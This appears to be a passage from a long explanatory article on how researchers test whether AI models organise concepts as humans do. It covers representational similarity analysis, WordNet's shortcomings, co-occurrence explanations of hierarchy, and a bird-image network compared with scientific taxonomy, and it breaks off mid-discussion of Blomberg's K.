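# Whose taxonomy should be the standard for judging whether an AI model's concepts are human-like?

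## What does it mean for a model's concepts to match human ones?

A neural network that labels photographs or continues a text turns each input into a long list of numbers, and its output depends on those numbers. It holds no written definition of a concept like "whale", so researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning ask whether the lists arrange the world roughly as people do, for example by placing owls near other birds and animals apart from tools. They often compare the model's arrangement with a classification that people have made, such as a dictionary-like database, the tree of evolutionary descent, the everyday categories of one community, data from many languages, or similarity judgements from volunteers. These classifications agree about a great deal but not everything, so a model can match one but not another.

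Part of the interest in matching human concepts is practical. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) review experiments in which networks generalised better after researchers brought the networks' internal representations closer to human judgements. They suggest that the same approach might help with the harder task of giving AI systems human values.

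### From numbers to similarity

A representation is the list of numbers inside a model that stands for a word, an image or another input. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that there are often several hundred of them instead of two. Distances between representations are as easy to compute as distances on a map. A common choice is cosine distance, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If "whale" lies closer to "salmon" than to "bat", researchers usually take this to mean that the model treats whales as more like salmon than like bats.

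This way of reading distance comes from psychology. In multidimensional scaling, which Roger Shepard helped to develop in the 1960s, researchers collect people's judgements of how alike things are and then place the things on a map so that similar ones lie close together. With a model, researchers start from the positions and infer the similarities. That inference can go wrong because, as Sucholutsky and colleagues point out, common measures give large numerical differences more weight than small ones, although a system may rely just as heavily on a signal that barely changes the numbers. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that stand out and overlooks others that matter to behaviour.

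Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a model and a group of people, treat the same things as similar. Matching behaviour does not establish it, because two image classifiers can give identical labels from different representations, just as two sorting programs can return the same list using different algorithms.

Besides measuring distances, researchers can study a model's representations with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the representations of a frozen model to predict a label such as "mammal". If it predicts well, the representations contain that information, though the model may not use it. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct each representation from a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most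 strongly and try to infer what it represents. They still need a source for their categories with these methods. Before training a probe for "fish", for example, they must decide whether to include whales.

### Two tables and a correlation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a widely used way to measure representational alignment. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Suppose a researcher has a hundred nouns. She computes the distance between the model's representations of every pair and enters the results in a square table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The diagonal is all zeros, and each distance appears twice, once on either side of it, so she needs only the 4,950 distances on one side.

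She then makes a second table for the same nouns in the same order, using a reference classification, the category system she will score the model against. If the classification is a taxonomy, with categories nested inside broader categories, the entry for a pair might be the number of steps between the two nouns. She writes out half of each table as a column of 4,950 numbers and correlates the two columns. A score near 1 means that pairs far apart in the model are also far apart in the classification. A score near 0 means that distances in one don't predict distances in the other, and a score below 0 means that pairs far apart in one tend to be close together in the other.

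No one can know in advance which of the model's numbers corresponds to which neuron in a brain, let alone to which branch of a taxonomy. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explained in *Representational geometry* (2013) that comparing tables of distances makes that matching unnecessary. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), Nili, Wingfield and colleagues recommend correlating ranks instead of raw distances, on the assumption that a theory predicts which pairs should lie further apart but not by how much. Spearman's correlation compares ranks, and most of the studies below use it.

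Neuroscientists often tested category schemes as hypotheses about the brain. A researcher would write down a table in which animals resemble animals and objects resemble objects, then measure how well it fitted recordings from the visual cortex. If the fit was poor, the researcher concluded that the scheme was wrong about the brain. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) describes this method as hypothesis-driven RSA and applies it to language models. Studies of whether a model is human-like use the same calculation but treat the scheme as the standard, so a poor fit counts against the model.

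The resulting score can be hard to interpret. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with seven counterparts that had further training on images. Their reference was WordNet, a database of English word senses linked by relations such as "is a kind of", and they averaged over 100 samples of 100 concepts each. The models correlated with WordNet at 0.38 to 0.43, while each model correlated with its image-trained partner at 0.95 to 0.99. Qin and colleagues wanted to know whether training on images reorganises a model's taxonomy, and the results show fairly clearly that it hardly does. It is less clear what a score of 0.4 implies about how human-like the models' concepts are, because the shortfall could come from the models, from differences between WordNet and the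 way people think, or from the method of measurement.

Two measures of similarity can give opposite results for the same pair of systems. Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same two signals, A and B, but one devotes 99% of its neurons to A and the other devotes 99% to B. The systems would come out as very dissimilar under RSA and as identical under a regression from one to the other.

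### Distance in a tree

To fill in the second table from a taxonomy, one needs a rule for how far apart two categories lie. A common rule is lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance: how far up the taxonomy one must go before both categories fall under the same heading. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, define it for an image whose true class is y and which a model has labelled y′:

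D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(N(y, y′))

Here N(y, y′) is the lowest category that contains both classes. The function f assigns each category in the tree a number, either its depth below the root or its information content, which is higher for narrower categories.

A small tree might have "thing" at depth 0, "animal" and "vehicle" at 1, "mammal" and "car" at 2, and "cat" and "dog" at 3. A model that mistakes a cat for a dog scores 3 − 2 = 1, because the two meet at "mammal". Mistaking a cat for a car scores 3 − 0 = 3, because they meet only at "thing". Mistaking a car for a cat scores 2, because "car" is higher in the tree than "cat", so the formula is not symmetrical.

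Shi and colleagues apply the measure to a model's wrong answers rather than its representations. Among 75 image models, those that made milder mistakes by this measure on the standard ImageNet photographs also tended to be more accurate on unusual images such as sketches. The same measure can supply the distances for RSA, and in both uses the result depends on the tree.

### Four animals, three verdicts

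An invented example shows this dependence. Suppose a model has representations of a whale, a bat, a sparrow and a salmon, with the six pairwise distances in the table below. One possible reference is a phylogeny, a tree of evolutionary descent. The whale and bat meet one level above the individual animals, at the mammals. The sparrow joins them at the second level, in the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles, and the salmon joins at the third. A second reference is a simple lexical tree, which places mammal, bird and fish side by side under "animal". A third is a folk taxonomy, the way a community classifies living things in its everyday language and practice. In this example, the community groups whales with fish and bats with birds.

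| Pair | Model distance | Phylogeny | Lexical tree | Folk tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale–salmon | 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| bat–sparrow | 0.35 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| salmon–sparrow | 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| whale–bat | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| whale–sparrow | 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| salmon–bat | 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Spearman correlation with the model | | −0.12 | −0.13 | +0.83 |

The folk score is the Spearman correlation between the model's distances and the folk tree's. The model's distances are ranked 1 to 6, from smallest to largest. In the folk tree, whale–salmon and bat–sparrow tie for the first two places, so each gets the average rank of 1.5. The other four pairs tie for places three to six, so each gets 4.5. The mean rank is 3.5 in both sets, and subtracting it leaves −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the model and −2, −2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for the folk tree. Multiplying each model value by the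 matching folk value and adding the products gives 5 + 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 12. The squared values add up to 17.5 for the model and 12 for the folk tree, so the correlation is 12 / √(17.5 × 12), or about 0.83.

A researcher who compared the model with the phylogeny would therefore report no sign of human-like organisation, while a colleague who used the folk tree would report a great deal of it, even though the model, the animals and the statistic were the same. The model's score of 0.83 against the folk tree is the highest possible, because that tree contains ties and the model's distances do not. The maximum is about 0.93 for the phylogeny and about 0.65 for the lexical tree, which makes raw scores against different trees awkward to compare. The lexical score also depends entirely on where the model ranks whale–bat, the only pair whose distance in that tree differs from the others.

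Ties of this kind are common in taxonomies, and Nili and colleagues found that Spearman's correlation gives inflated scores to references that contain them. They recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, which here gives −0.07, −0.07 and +0.53. The gap between the references remains, but it depends on which animals are compared. With salmon, trout, sparrow and robin, all three trees would put the two fish together and the two birds together, so the choice of tree would not affect the ranking.

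A high score also does not show why the model's groupings match the folk tree. With only six pairs, one random ordering in fifteen would fit the tree this well. Even with enough pairs to rule out luck, the model might be grouping animals by habitat or outline, without having anything like the community's idea of a fish. This problem also arises in real research. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes the match between language models and people's choices about words largely to concreteness, the degree to which a word names something one can perceive.

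### What researchers use as the reference

Researchers use, or could use, five kinds of reference to judge whether a model's concepts match human ones. Lexical databases are the most convenient, and *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses WordNet "as a representation of human conceptual hierarchy". Scientific classifications use either Linnaean ranks such as order, family and genus, traditionally based on visible traits, or a phylogeny. Folk taxonomies record how speakers of a particular language, often in a particular place, sort the plants and animals around them. Data from many languages allow a comparison that does not start from English. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), for example, used two multilingual models to compare relations among 196 basic concepts across 81 languages.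 Similarity judgements don't require an existing taxonomy. For example, 12,340 people produced the 4.7 million judgements in the THINGS database by looking at three pictures at a time and picking the odd one out.

Two standards for human-like concepts can agree. When Chen and colleagues trained image models to match patterns in people's brain scans, the models came closer to WordNet's taxonomy, and their agreement with human odd-one-out choices rose from 43.74% to 49.94%, where guessing would give about 33%. But each of these standards comes from only some people. Sucholutsky and colleagues count the choice of which humans to align a system with among the risks of this research, because the choice may be implicit and may introduce biases.

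### Accurate, human-like or understandable

Even with an agreed reference, the phrase "human-aligned" is still ambiguous. Readers may take it to mean that the model gets the right answer, that it resembles people, or that its users can understand it.

A model can be accurate without organising its concepts as people do. The model in the four-animal example could name every animal correctly, because its four points are well separated, regardless of its score against any tree. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite evidence that better-performing object recognition models often match human similarity judgements less well. In work on chatbots, "human-aligned" can also describe models trained on human feedback, but the answer a person prefers from an AI may differ from the one they would give themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, found that such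 training can make a model's behaviour less human-like even when all the data come from people.

Whether people can understand a model has to be tested separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on six image models. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed participants examples of what activated each one. Some participants then clicked on the spot in a new image where they thought the feature would respond, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people. The correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its clicking score was −0.48, far from statistically significant. Agreement with human judgements of broad similarity, taken from THINGS, correlated with the clicking score at 0.84, but agreement on fine visual detail showed no reliable link. Participants' confidence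 was also a poor guide, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

The experiment covered only six models, too few to rule out that accuracy matters somewhat in one direction or the other. On a second dataset, the correlation with broad similarity fell to 0.71 and was no longer significant. The experiment does show that a model can be among the most accurate and still have features that people struggle to interpret. The participants were native English speakers recruited online, and Colin and colleagues did not test whether speakers of other languages would find the same features easy or hard to interpret.

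## What does agreement with WordNet show?

Much of the evidence that language models arrange concepts as people do relies on WordNet. The models do agree with WordNet, though only modestly on some measures. But simple counts of which words occur near each other produce much of the same agreement, and WordNet often differs from what English speakers say when asked what kind of thing something is.

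### From "dog" to "entity"

WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a group of words that share a sense. "Dog", "domestic dog" and *Canis familiaris* form one synset, while "dog" meaning a sausage belongs to another. The most important kind of link between synsets connects one to its hypernym, a synset for a broader category. "Bird", for example, is a hypernym of "owl". Of the 82,115 noun synsets, more than 90% have at least one hypernym, but only 25% have a link from a part to its whole.

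A team at Princeton University began building WordNet, an English database, in 1985, and its lexicographers updated it until 2006. The team was interested in psychology as well as lexicography. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* (Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari, 2001) quotes a team member, Christiane Fellbaum, who wrote that a network seemed "consistent with evidence for the way speakers organize their mental lexicons". Her claim is about WordNet's general form and doesn't imply that speakers would recognise each link.

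In version 3.0, the hypernyms of "dog" run as follows:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

"Dog" and "animal" are everyday words, but the six categories WordNet puts between them come mostly from zoology, and few people use "placental" or "chordate" in conversation. Near the top of the hierarchy, "whole" and "physical entity" are abstractions that the lexicographers needed to join everything into one structure.

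"Dog" has a second hypernym, "domestic animal", which sits directly under "animal". The shortest route to "animal" is therefore two steps from "dog" and seven from "wolf". Researchers who want a tree have to delete one of the two links from "dog" to its hypernyms, and their choice changes the distances.

### The default answer key

WordNet became a standard for image models through ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare those models from 2009. ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet's noun synsets, so every label came with a place in WordNet's hierarchy. Shi and colleagues used that hierarchy to measure how bad a model's mistakes were.

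Researchers studying language models also adopted WordNet. Chen, Lin and Klein (2020), in *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models*, trained models to rebuild small pieces of WordNet from a jumbled list of terms, using 761 English trees. WordNet was convenient because it is large and machine-readable and covers far more than plants and animals.

Researchers usually need to tidy WordNet before using it. When Qin and colleagues prepared a set of questions about categories, they started with 1,216 nouns and dropped 315, many because the hypernyms were too abstract or because WordNet classified the noun oddly. For instance, it lists "bubble" as a kind of ball. A score therefore often measures agreement with a version of WordNet that the researchers have already edited towards their own sense of what is reasonable.

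### A right angle for every narrower concept

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known geometric account of hierarchy in language models. It studies the last step of a model's computation, when the model has already turned the text so far into one vector, or list of numbers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding. The better a token's unembedding lines up with the text's vector, the more probable that token is to come next.

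Suppose there is a direction for "animal". Adding it to the text's vector should make animal words more likely. It should not change the balance between mammals and birds, because then it would be a direction for some mixture of "animal" and "mammal". From this requirement Park and colleagues prove that every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal vector, and that every other word must have an inner product of zero. "Cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. They also prove that the vector for a narrower concept is the broader concept's vector plus an addition at right angles to it:

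ℓ(bird) = ℓ(animal) + δ, where ℓ(animal) · δ = 0

If the animal vector were (2, 0, 0), the bird vector might be (2, 1, 0) and the fish vector (2, 0, 1). Moving from bird to fish changes the last two numbers but not the first, which represents animal. When a category divides into several kinds, the vectors for the kinds are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three kinds and a tetrahedron for four.

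Real models satisfy this only approximately. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model and found that the geometry lined up with WordNet's hierarchy. They added Meta's LLaMA-3 in the final version of the paper. Before measuring angles, they "whitened" the vocabulary, which means they rescaled the token vectors to spread equally in all directions.

The problem starts with whitening. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. They also found them for real animal categories when they replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. Almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles when the space has many dimensions. In n dimensions,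 the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048-dimensional vectors.

A small example shows why nested categories produce right angles. Suppose three unrelated words, say "oboe", "gravel" and "Tuesday", have vectors a, b and c of length 1, all at right angles to each other. An invented category containing all three can be represented by their average, (a + b + c)/3, and a subcategory containing only "oboe" by a. The difference between the two is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the broader category is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The right angle appears because one list of words contains the other. WordNet supplied the lists in the original experiment, so the hierarchy was partly built into the measurement.

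This seriously weakens the right angles as evidence, but it doesn't show that language models lack WordNet's hierarchy. Other tests avoid the overlap between lists by comparing individual words.

### Hierarchy from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reports one of those tests and also offers an explanation for the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart assume that words close together in WordNet tend to occur close together in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". To check this assumption, they counted pairs of nouns within 16 words of each other in the November 2023 English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs and ignoring words outside their vocabulary of WordNet nouns.

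Common words meet often by chance, so the raw counts need correcting. If Pi and Pj are the frequencies of two words and Pij is the frequency with which they occur together, the corrected value is:

M*ij = (Pij − PiPj) / ½(Pij + PiPj)

The value is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they appear together three times as often. It always lies between −2 and 2. For pairs near the chance level, it is almost the same as pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of Pij/PiPj, which linguists have long used for this purpose.

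Nava and Wyart then averaged M* over pairs of words at each distance in WordNet. The average falls roughly exponentially:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The average is 0.57 for words one step apart in the hierarchy, 0.17 at two steps and 0.05 at three, so each extra step cuts it by about 71%. The theory does not account for how individual pairs vary around these averages.

The link to geometry is word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. Earlier work had shown that the leading eigenvectors of M* give a good approximation of these vectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching, and a pattern with a large eigenvalue accounts for much of how the words spread out in the embedding.

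Nava and Wyart prove what these patterns look like when M* depends only on distance in a regular tree, where every branch divides in the same way. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged. If a pattern is positive on one branch, negative on the other and zero elsewhere, the two branches' contributions to any word outside them cancel, because that word is equally far from both. Multiplying such a pattern by M* therefore gives another of the same kind on the same two branches. As a result, each eigenvector either varies only with depth or contrasts the branches below a single word.

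The patterns come in this order because nearby words have larger values of M*. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign everywhere. Among the leading contrasts, those between big branches have eigenvalues at least as large as those between small ones. This is because the matrix for a split in a short branch is the upper-left corner of the matrix for a taller one, and cutting a symmetric matrix down to its corner can't raise its largest eigenvalue.

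Four words at the bottom of a small tree are enough to see it. "Flower" and "tree" are both two steps from each other through "plant", "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart through "animal", and any plant is four steps from any animal. Putting those distances into the fitted curve gives these eigenvalues:

| Pattern across the four words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Same sign on all four | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | 2.11 |
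| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The broad division between plants and animals comes before the finer ones, even though the calculation uses only the rule that closer words have higher values and doesn't refer to any category.

For the main test, Nava and Wyart drew thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with those in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec-style vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than when the researchers shuffled the words, even when they shuffled only within each tree. The match also held for trees under "cognition", so it is not confined to living things. But only 21 starting words had enough branches below them to build 15-word trees. For seven-word trees, 144 did, and most of these still matched the predictions better than their shuffled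 versions.

Nava and Wyart also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and found Park and colleagues' right angles in those too. The curve takes WordNet distances as its input, so the artificial vectors contain the tree from the start, which weakens this result. Real Wikipedia counts are stronger evidence, because they have much of the predicted structure without having the tree built in.

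### Are these still human concepts?

Few people would say that a table of word counts has the concept of a bird. So if the table has the same geometry as Gemma's vocabulary, that geometry is poor evidence that Gemma has the concept.

The best reply is that the counts come from text that people wrote. Writers put "owl" near "bird" because they think of owls as birds, so the statistics of text partly reflect human categories, and a model that learns the statistics may learn the categories too. We can't tell whether a structure is human-like just from knowing how it arose. Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry may be useful to a model but deny that its usefulness produces it. Their theory covers word2vec, not the training of a language model. They found a much weaker match in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model than in the unembeddings.

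For this reply to work, a model should use its categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the intermediate layers of four models. Its method learns a linear map from the representation of a thing to the representation of its category, with a separate map for each level of a hierarchy and each of five domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics). Running a map backwards gives a direction for each category. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this one can handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

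Sakata and colleagues then edited the models while they were running. With the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany and checked whether Germany became the more probable answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded for 57% of the organisms tested, compared with 18% when each category's direction was just the average of its members. The directions also identified the right category for 72% of organisms. Results varied considerably by model, and on items common to all four, edits to organisms worked only 12% of the time in Qwen3 14B. All these figures come from items that the models had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so they show how a model uses the knowledge it has, not how much it has.

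This partly answers the objection, because an unused table of counts has no behaviour to change. It supports the claim that some models use hierarchical categories, but it doesn't show that the categories are human ones, because correctness is still judged against WordNet. One of the errors that Sakata and colleagues list is a dolphin that the Llama directions placed correctly among the cetaceans but, one level up, among the fish. This counts as an error because the organism data came from Park and colleagues' WordNet hierarchy, in which dolphins are mammals, although many people have called them fish.

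Two models can also have similar taxonomies but differ in how well they use them. The language models that Qin and colleagues studied had nearly the same geometry as their image-trained partners, and in most pairs the two did about equally well when asked directly whether a cat is a feline, for example. But the image-trained model did better on a harder task in six of the seven pairs, although neither model was given a picture during the test. For this task, the researchers wrote text descriptions of 1,342 photographs and asked yes-or-no questions in which a broader word replaced the original one, such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also rejected four wrong categories.

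Qin and colleagues found the difference when they looked at words in context. In the one pair of models they examined closely, the image-trained model more cleanly separated questions with a true category relation from questions with a false one. Comparing fixed word vectors with WordNet misses this, so the two models would be rated equally human-like even though one was better at applying its knowledge.

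Nava and Wyart's result suggests that such comparisons should report the score of plain word counts next to the model's. If a language model correlates with WordNet at 0.4 and word2vec does about as well on the same words, the 0.4 is weak evidence of what the larger model has learned.

### What speakers say

All of this depends on WordNet being a fair record of human categories. Cao, Teufel and colleagues tested this in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (2024). They asked 48 crowdworkers to complete sentences such as "a [word] is a kind of a ..." with up to five nouns. The sentences covered 1,304 words and six relations: broader categories, narrower categories, parts, wholes, opposites and synonyms. Four people completed each sentence. After exclusions, the researchers had 28,494 combinations of a word, a relation and an answer.

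More than 60% of people's answers had no direct link of any kind in WordNet. Agreement was especially poor for broader categories (hypernyms), the relation most studies of models depend on. Of 11,739 such answers, 932 (about 8%) matched a direct hypernym and another 1,895 matched one further up the chain, for a total of 24%. People tended to skip levels. For example, someone asked what kind of thing a dog is will probably say "animal" rather than "canine".

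Common answers did not reliably match WordNet either. For broader and narrower categories, the share of answers with a direct WordNet link rose at first as answers became more common, then levelled off, and fell to zero for the most common answers.

Path length matched people's answers worst. Many similarity measures assume that words separated by fewer links are closer in meaning. Cao and colleagues took the answers that lay on the right WordNet chain and correlated the number of steps to each answer with how often people gave it. A strong negative correlation would have supported the assumption, but the values were −0.09 for broader categories and −0.18 for narrower ones. The researchers suggest that people favour the level that is easiest to think of, which lexicographers have no particular reason to put one step away.

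The study has limits. Each sentence had only four participants, all of them lived in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and nobody told them which sense of a word to consider. Some unmatched answers may be careless. How readily "animal" comes to mind for "dog" is also different from how similar a dog is to a wolf, so the result doesn't rule out path length as a measure of similarity between animals. But it undermines the idea that each step in WordNet corresponds to a similar step in people's minds, which researchers assume when they fill a distance table by counting links.

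Some of the links researchers have counted as model errors may be closer to ordinary usage than WordNet is. When Chen, Lin and Klein had models rebuild WordNet trees, 38.8% of the wrong links joined a term to a higher ancestor and skipped the level between. One model put "botfly" and "horsefly" directly under "fly", where WordNet has "gadfly" in between. Cao and colleagues' volunteers skipped levels in much the same way. Nobody has compared the models and the volunteers on the same words, so this is only a suspicion, but it would be easy to test.

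### Prey next to chordates

Some of WordNet's oddities are logical faults as well as departures from ordinary speech. Gangemi and colleagues examined the upper levels of version 1.6 using a distinction between types, which a thing can't stop belonging to (such as person), and roles, which it can take up or lose (such as student). A role should never sit above a type, because every member of the type would then have to play the role permanently.

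WordNet broke this rule. Placing "person" under "organism" is fine, but WordNet also placed it under "causal agent", a category that included germicides. It listed "chordate" and "larva" directly under "animal", alongside "prey", "captive" and "work animal". A rabbit is always a chordate, but it is prey only when something hunts it. Gangemi and colleagues also found individual places, such as Macao, listed as if they were kinds of territory.

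Later editors reworked the top of the hierarchy. Version 1.6 had nine starting points for nouns, whereas the version that Chen, Lin and Klein used has a single root, "entity", which divides into "physical entity" and "abstraction". Lower down, the hierarchy still mixes biological categories with categories based on use, as the second parent of "dog", "domestic animal", shows. This mixture hardly matters to someone looking up a word, and people do think about animals both by what they are and by what they are for. It matters when a researcher treats all the links as equal steps, because the link from "chordate" to "animal" expresses a different sort of relation from the link from "domestic animal" to "animal".

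### English slots for other languages

WordNet has versions in many other languages, but they often share its structure, so they may not answer the worry that the standard reflects only English. Chen, Lin and Klein converted their English trees into nine languages using an international collection that matches terms in each language to English synsets. The Finnish wordnet covered 99.6% of the synsets in their trees, but the Albanian one, which they did not use, covered only 3.6%.

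If the target language had no term for an English category, the conversion removed that category and then everything below it that no longer connected to the top. It could not add a category that the other language has and English lacks, or move a word to a different branch. Even the near-complete Finnish coverage shows only that Finnish has a term for almost every English category. It doesn't show that Finnish speakers would have drawn up the same categories.

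Models rebuilt the converted trees less well than the English ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best English model scored 63.5 without dictionary definitions, while the best models for the other languages scored from 38.0 (Catalan) to 58.7 (Chinese). Chen, Lin and Klein suggest that English trees may not be natural in other languages. They also point out that English models are generally better and that the sets of trees differed in size, so the scores can't show how much of the gap comes from the English categories.

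## What does agreement with scientific classification show?

Scientific classification depends less on English than WordNet does. Biologists in Helsinki and Tirana use the same Latin names for the same species, and they can settle many disputes with DNA instead of intuition. But biologists classify both by rank and by descent, and the two systems group some familiar animals differently. A model can also match either system without grouping animals as most people do.

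### Why "fish" is not a branch of the tree

Linnaean classification, the system of ranks that Carl Linnaeus devised in the eighteenth century, places the house sparrow in the genus *Passer*, the family Passeridae, the order Passeriformes and the class Aves. A phylogeny shows the order in which lineages split and often how long ago. Researchers can measure the distance between two species by counting steps through the ranks, as in WordNet, or by adding up the lengths of the branches between them in a phylogeny, usually in millions of years.

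Biologists who classify by descent accept only clades, groups that include an ancestor and all of its descendants. The everyday category "fish" is not a clade. Lungfish share a more recent ancestor with humans than with salmon, so the smallest clade that contains both lungfish and salmon also contains humans, frogs, birds and whales, including dolphins. Sakata and colleagues counted it as an error when their method placed a dolphin among the fish, but that placement would be correct if "fish" were the name of this clade.

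"Reptile" has the same problem. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but traditional Linnaean classification puts crocodiles and lizards in the class Reptilia and birds in their own class. A model that places crocodiles nearer to lizards than to sparrows therefore agrees with the traditional ranks and disagrees with the phylogeny. Birds and mammals are both clades, so the choice between the two classifications makes no difference for many everyday comparisons.

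Taxonomists have been redrawing ranks to fit clades, so the standard changes while researchers are using it. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, used photographs labelled under version 10.1 of a world bird list and had to reassign the orders and families to match version 15.1. Some of the newer families contain birds so unlike one another that zoologists recognised them as relatives only from molecular evidence. A model trained on photographs could therefore score lower under a new edition of the list, even though the model has not changed. The edition also matters in studies of people, where researchers have compared folk bird names with checklists from both 1974 and 2023.

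### Ten thousand birds and no family tree

Sun's study tests how much of the scientific classification a network can recover from appearance. The network was a ResNet34, an image-recognition model with 34 layers, and the photographs came from a collection of 4.8 million images of 10,922 bird species. Sun removed duplicates and pictures without birds, then trained the network to name the species. The names formed a flat list, so training penalized the network as much for mistaking a mallard for another duck as for mistaking it for an ostrich. The network correctly named the species in 87.6% of the validation photographs.

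Sun represented each species by its 512 weights in the network's last layer. A clustering program then joined the species with the most similar weights, step by step, into a tree. Sun counted a branch as taxonomically consistent if more than 85% of its species belonged to one family, and repeated the analysis for orders. The 391 consistent branches at the family level included 474 species from a different family than the majority, and the 94 at the order level included 533 species from a different order.

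The outliers make up only about 4% and 5% of the species, but the 85% rule keeps those figures low because it excludes mixed branches. Birds also have only about 250 families and fewer than 50 orders, so the clustering must have split some of them. Still, the network recovered much of the classification without any information about families or orders, although it was trained to distinguish species using labels that taxonomists supplied.

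The outliers resemble the birds around them in body shape and way of life. Tinamous, compact ground-dwelling birds from Central and South America, ended up deep among the landfowl, the order that includes chickens and quails. So did buttonquails, lyrebirds and some ground cuckoos. Swallows clustered with swifts, which also catch insects in flight. Owls clustered with nightjars, which also have large eyes and camouflaged plumage, and with hawks and falcons, which also have hooked beaks. Penguins clustered with petrels and auks, but only the auks were out of place, because petrels are close relatives of penguins.

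Genetic evidence places the tinamous, which can fly, among the ostriches, rheas, kiwis, emus and cassowaries. Those five formed a cluster of large or flightless-looking birds that would seem correct to most people. But a group that includes the flightless birds and leaves out the tinamous omits some descendants of their common ancestor, just as "reptile" does by leaving out birds.

Another cluster, containing many extinct species, had little to do with biology. Sun suggests that they grouped together because the collection shows them as skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Some recently described species also grouped together, perhaps because the network had too few pictures of them. Sun removed 249 extinct, newly described or newly split species before the later analyses.

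Sun writes that the network "reinvented the classical taxonomy from Linnaeus to Audubon". The comparison is apt because Linnaeus and the network both classified mainly by appearance, and the resemblance between swifts and swallows misled both. Linnaeus put the common swift in the same genus as the barn swallow.

### Measuring descent in photographs

Sun also compared the network's representations directly with a phylogeny, using a statistic called Blomberg's K. The statistic measures how strongly related species resemble each other, compared with what random drift would produce. Under random drift, which biologists model as Brownian motion, a trait changes by small random steps along each branch of the tree. Two species that split recently have had little time to drift apart, so they should still be similar. For a single trait, the formula is:

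K = (MSE₀ / MSE in the data) ÷ (MSE₀ / MSE expected under drift)

MSE₀ is the average squared difference between the species' values and the value estimated for their common ancestor. MSE is the same quantity after a correction for shared ancestry. If relatives resemble each other closely, the correction accounts for much of the variation, so MSE falls and K rises. A K of 1 matches what random drift would produce. For representations with many dimensions, biologists use a version of K based on distances between species.

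Suppose four birds form two pairs of sister species, the members of each pair share half of their history since the ancestor of all four, and a trait can have the value 1 or −1. If sisters match and the two pairs differ, the ratio in the data is 1.5. Dividing that by 0.83, the ratio expected under drift, gives a K of 1.8. If sisters differ and each bird matches one in the other pair, as might happen when distantly related birds evolve the same look, the ratio is 0.5 and K is 0.6. No trait can score lower than 0.6 on this tree, so K doesn't run from 0 to 1.

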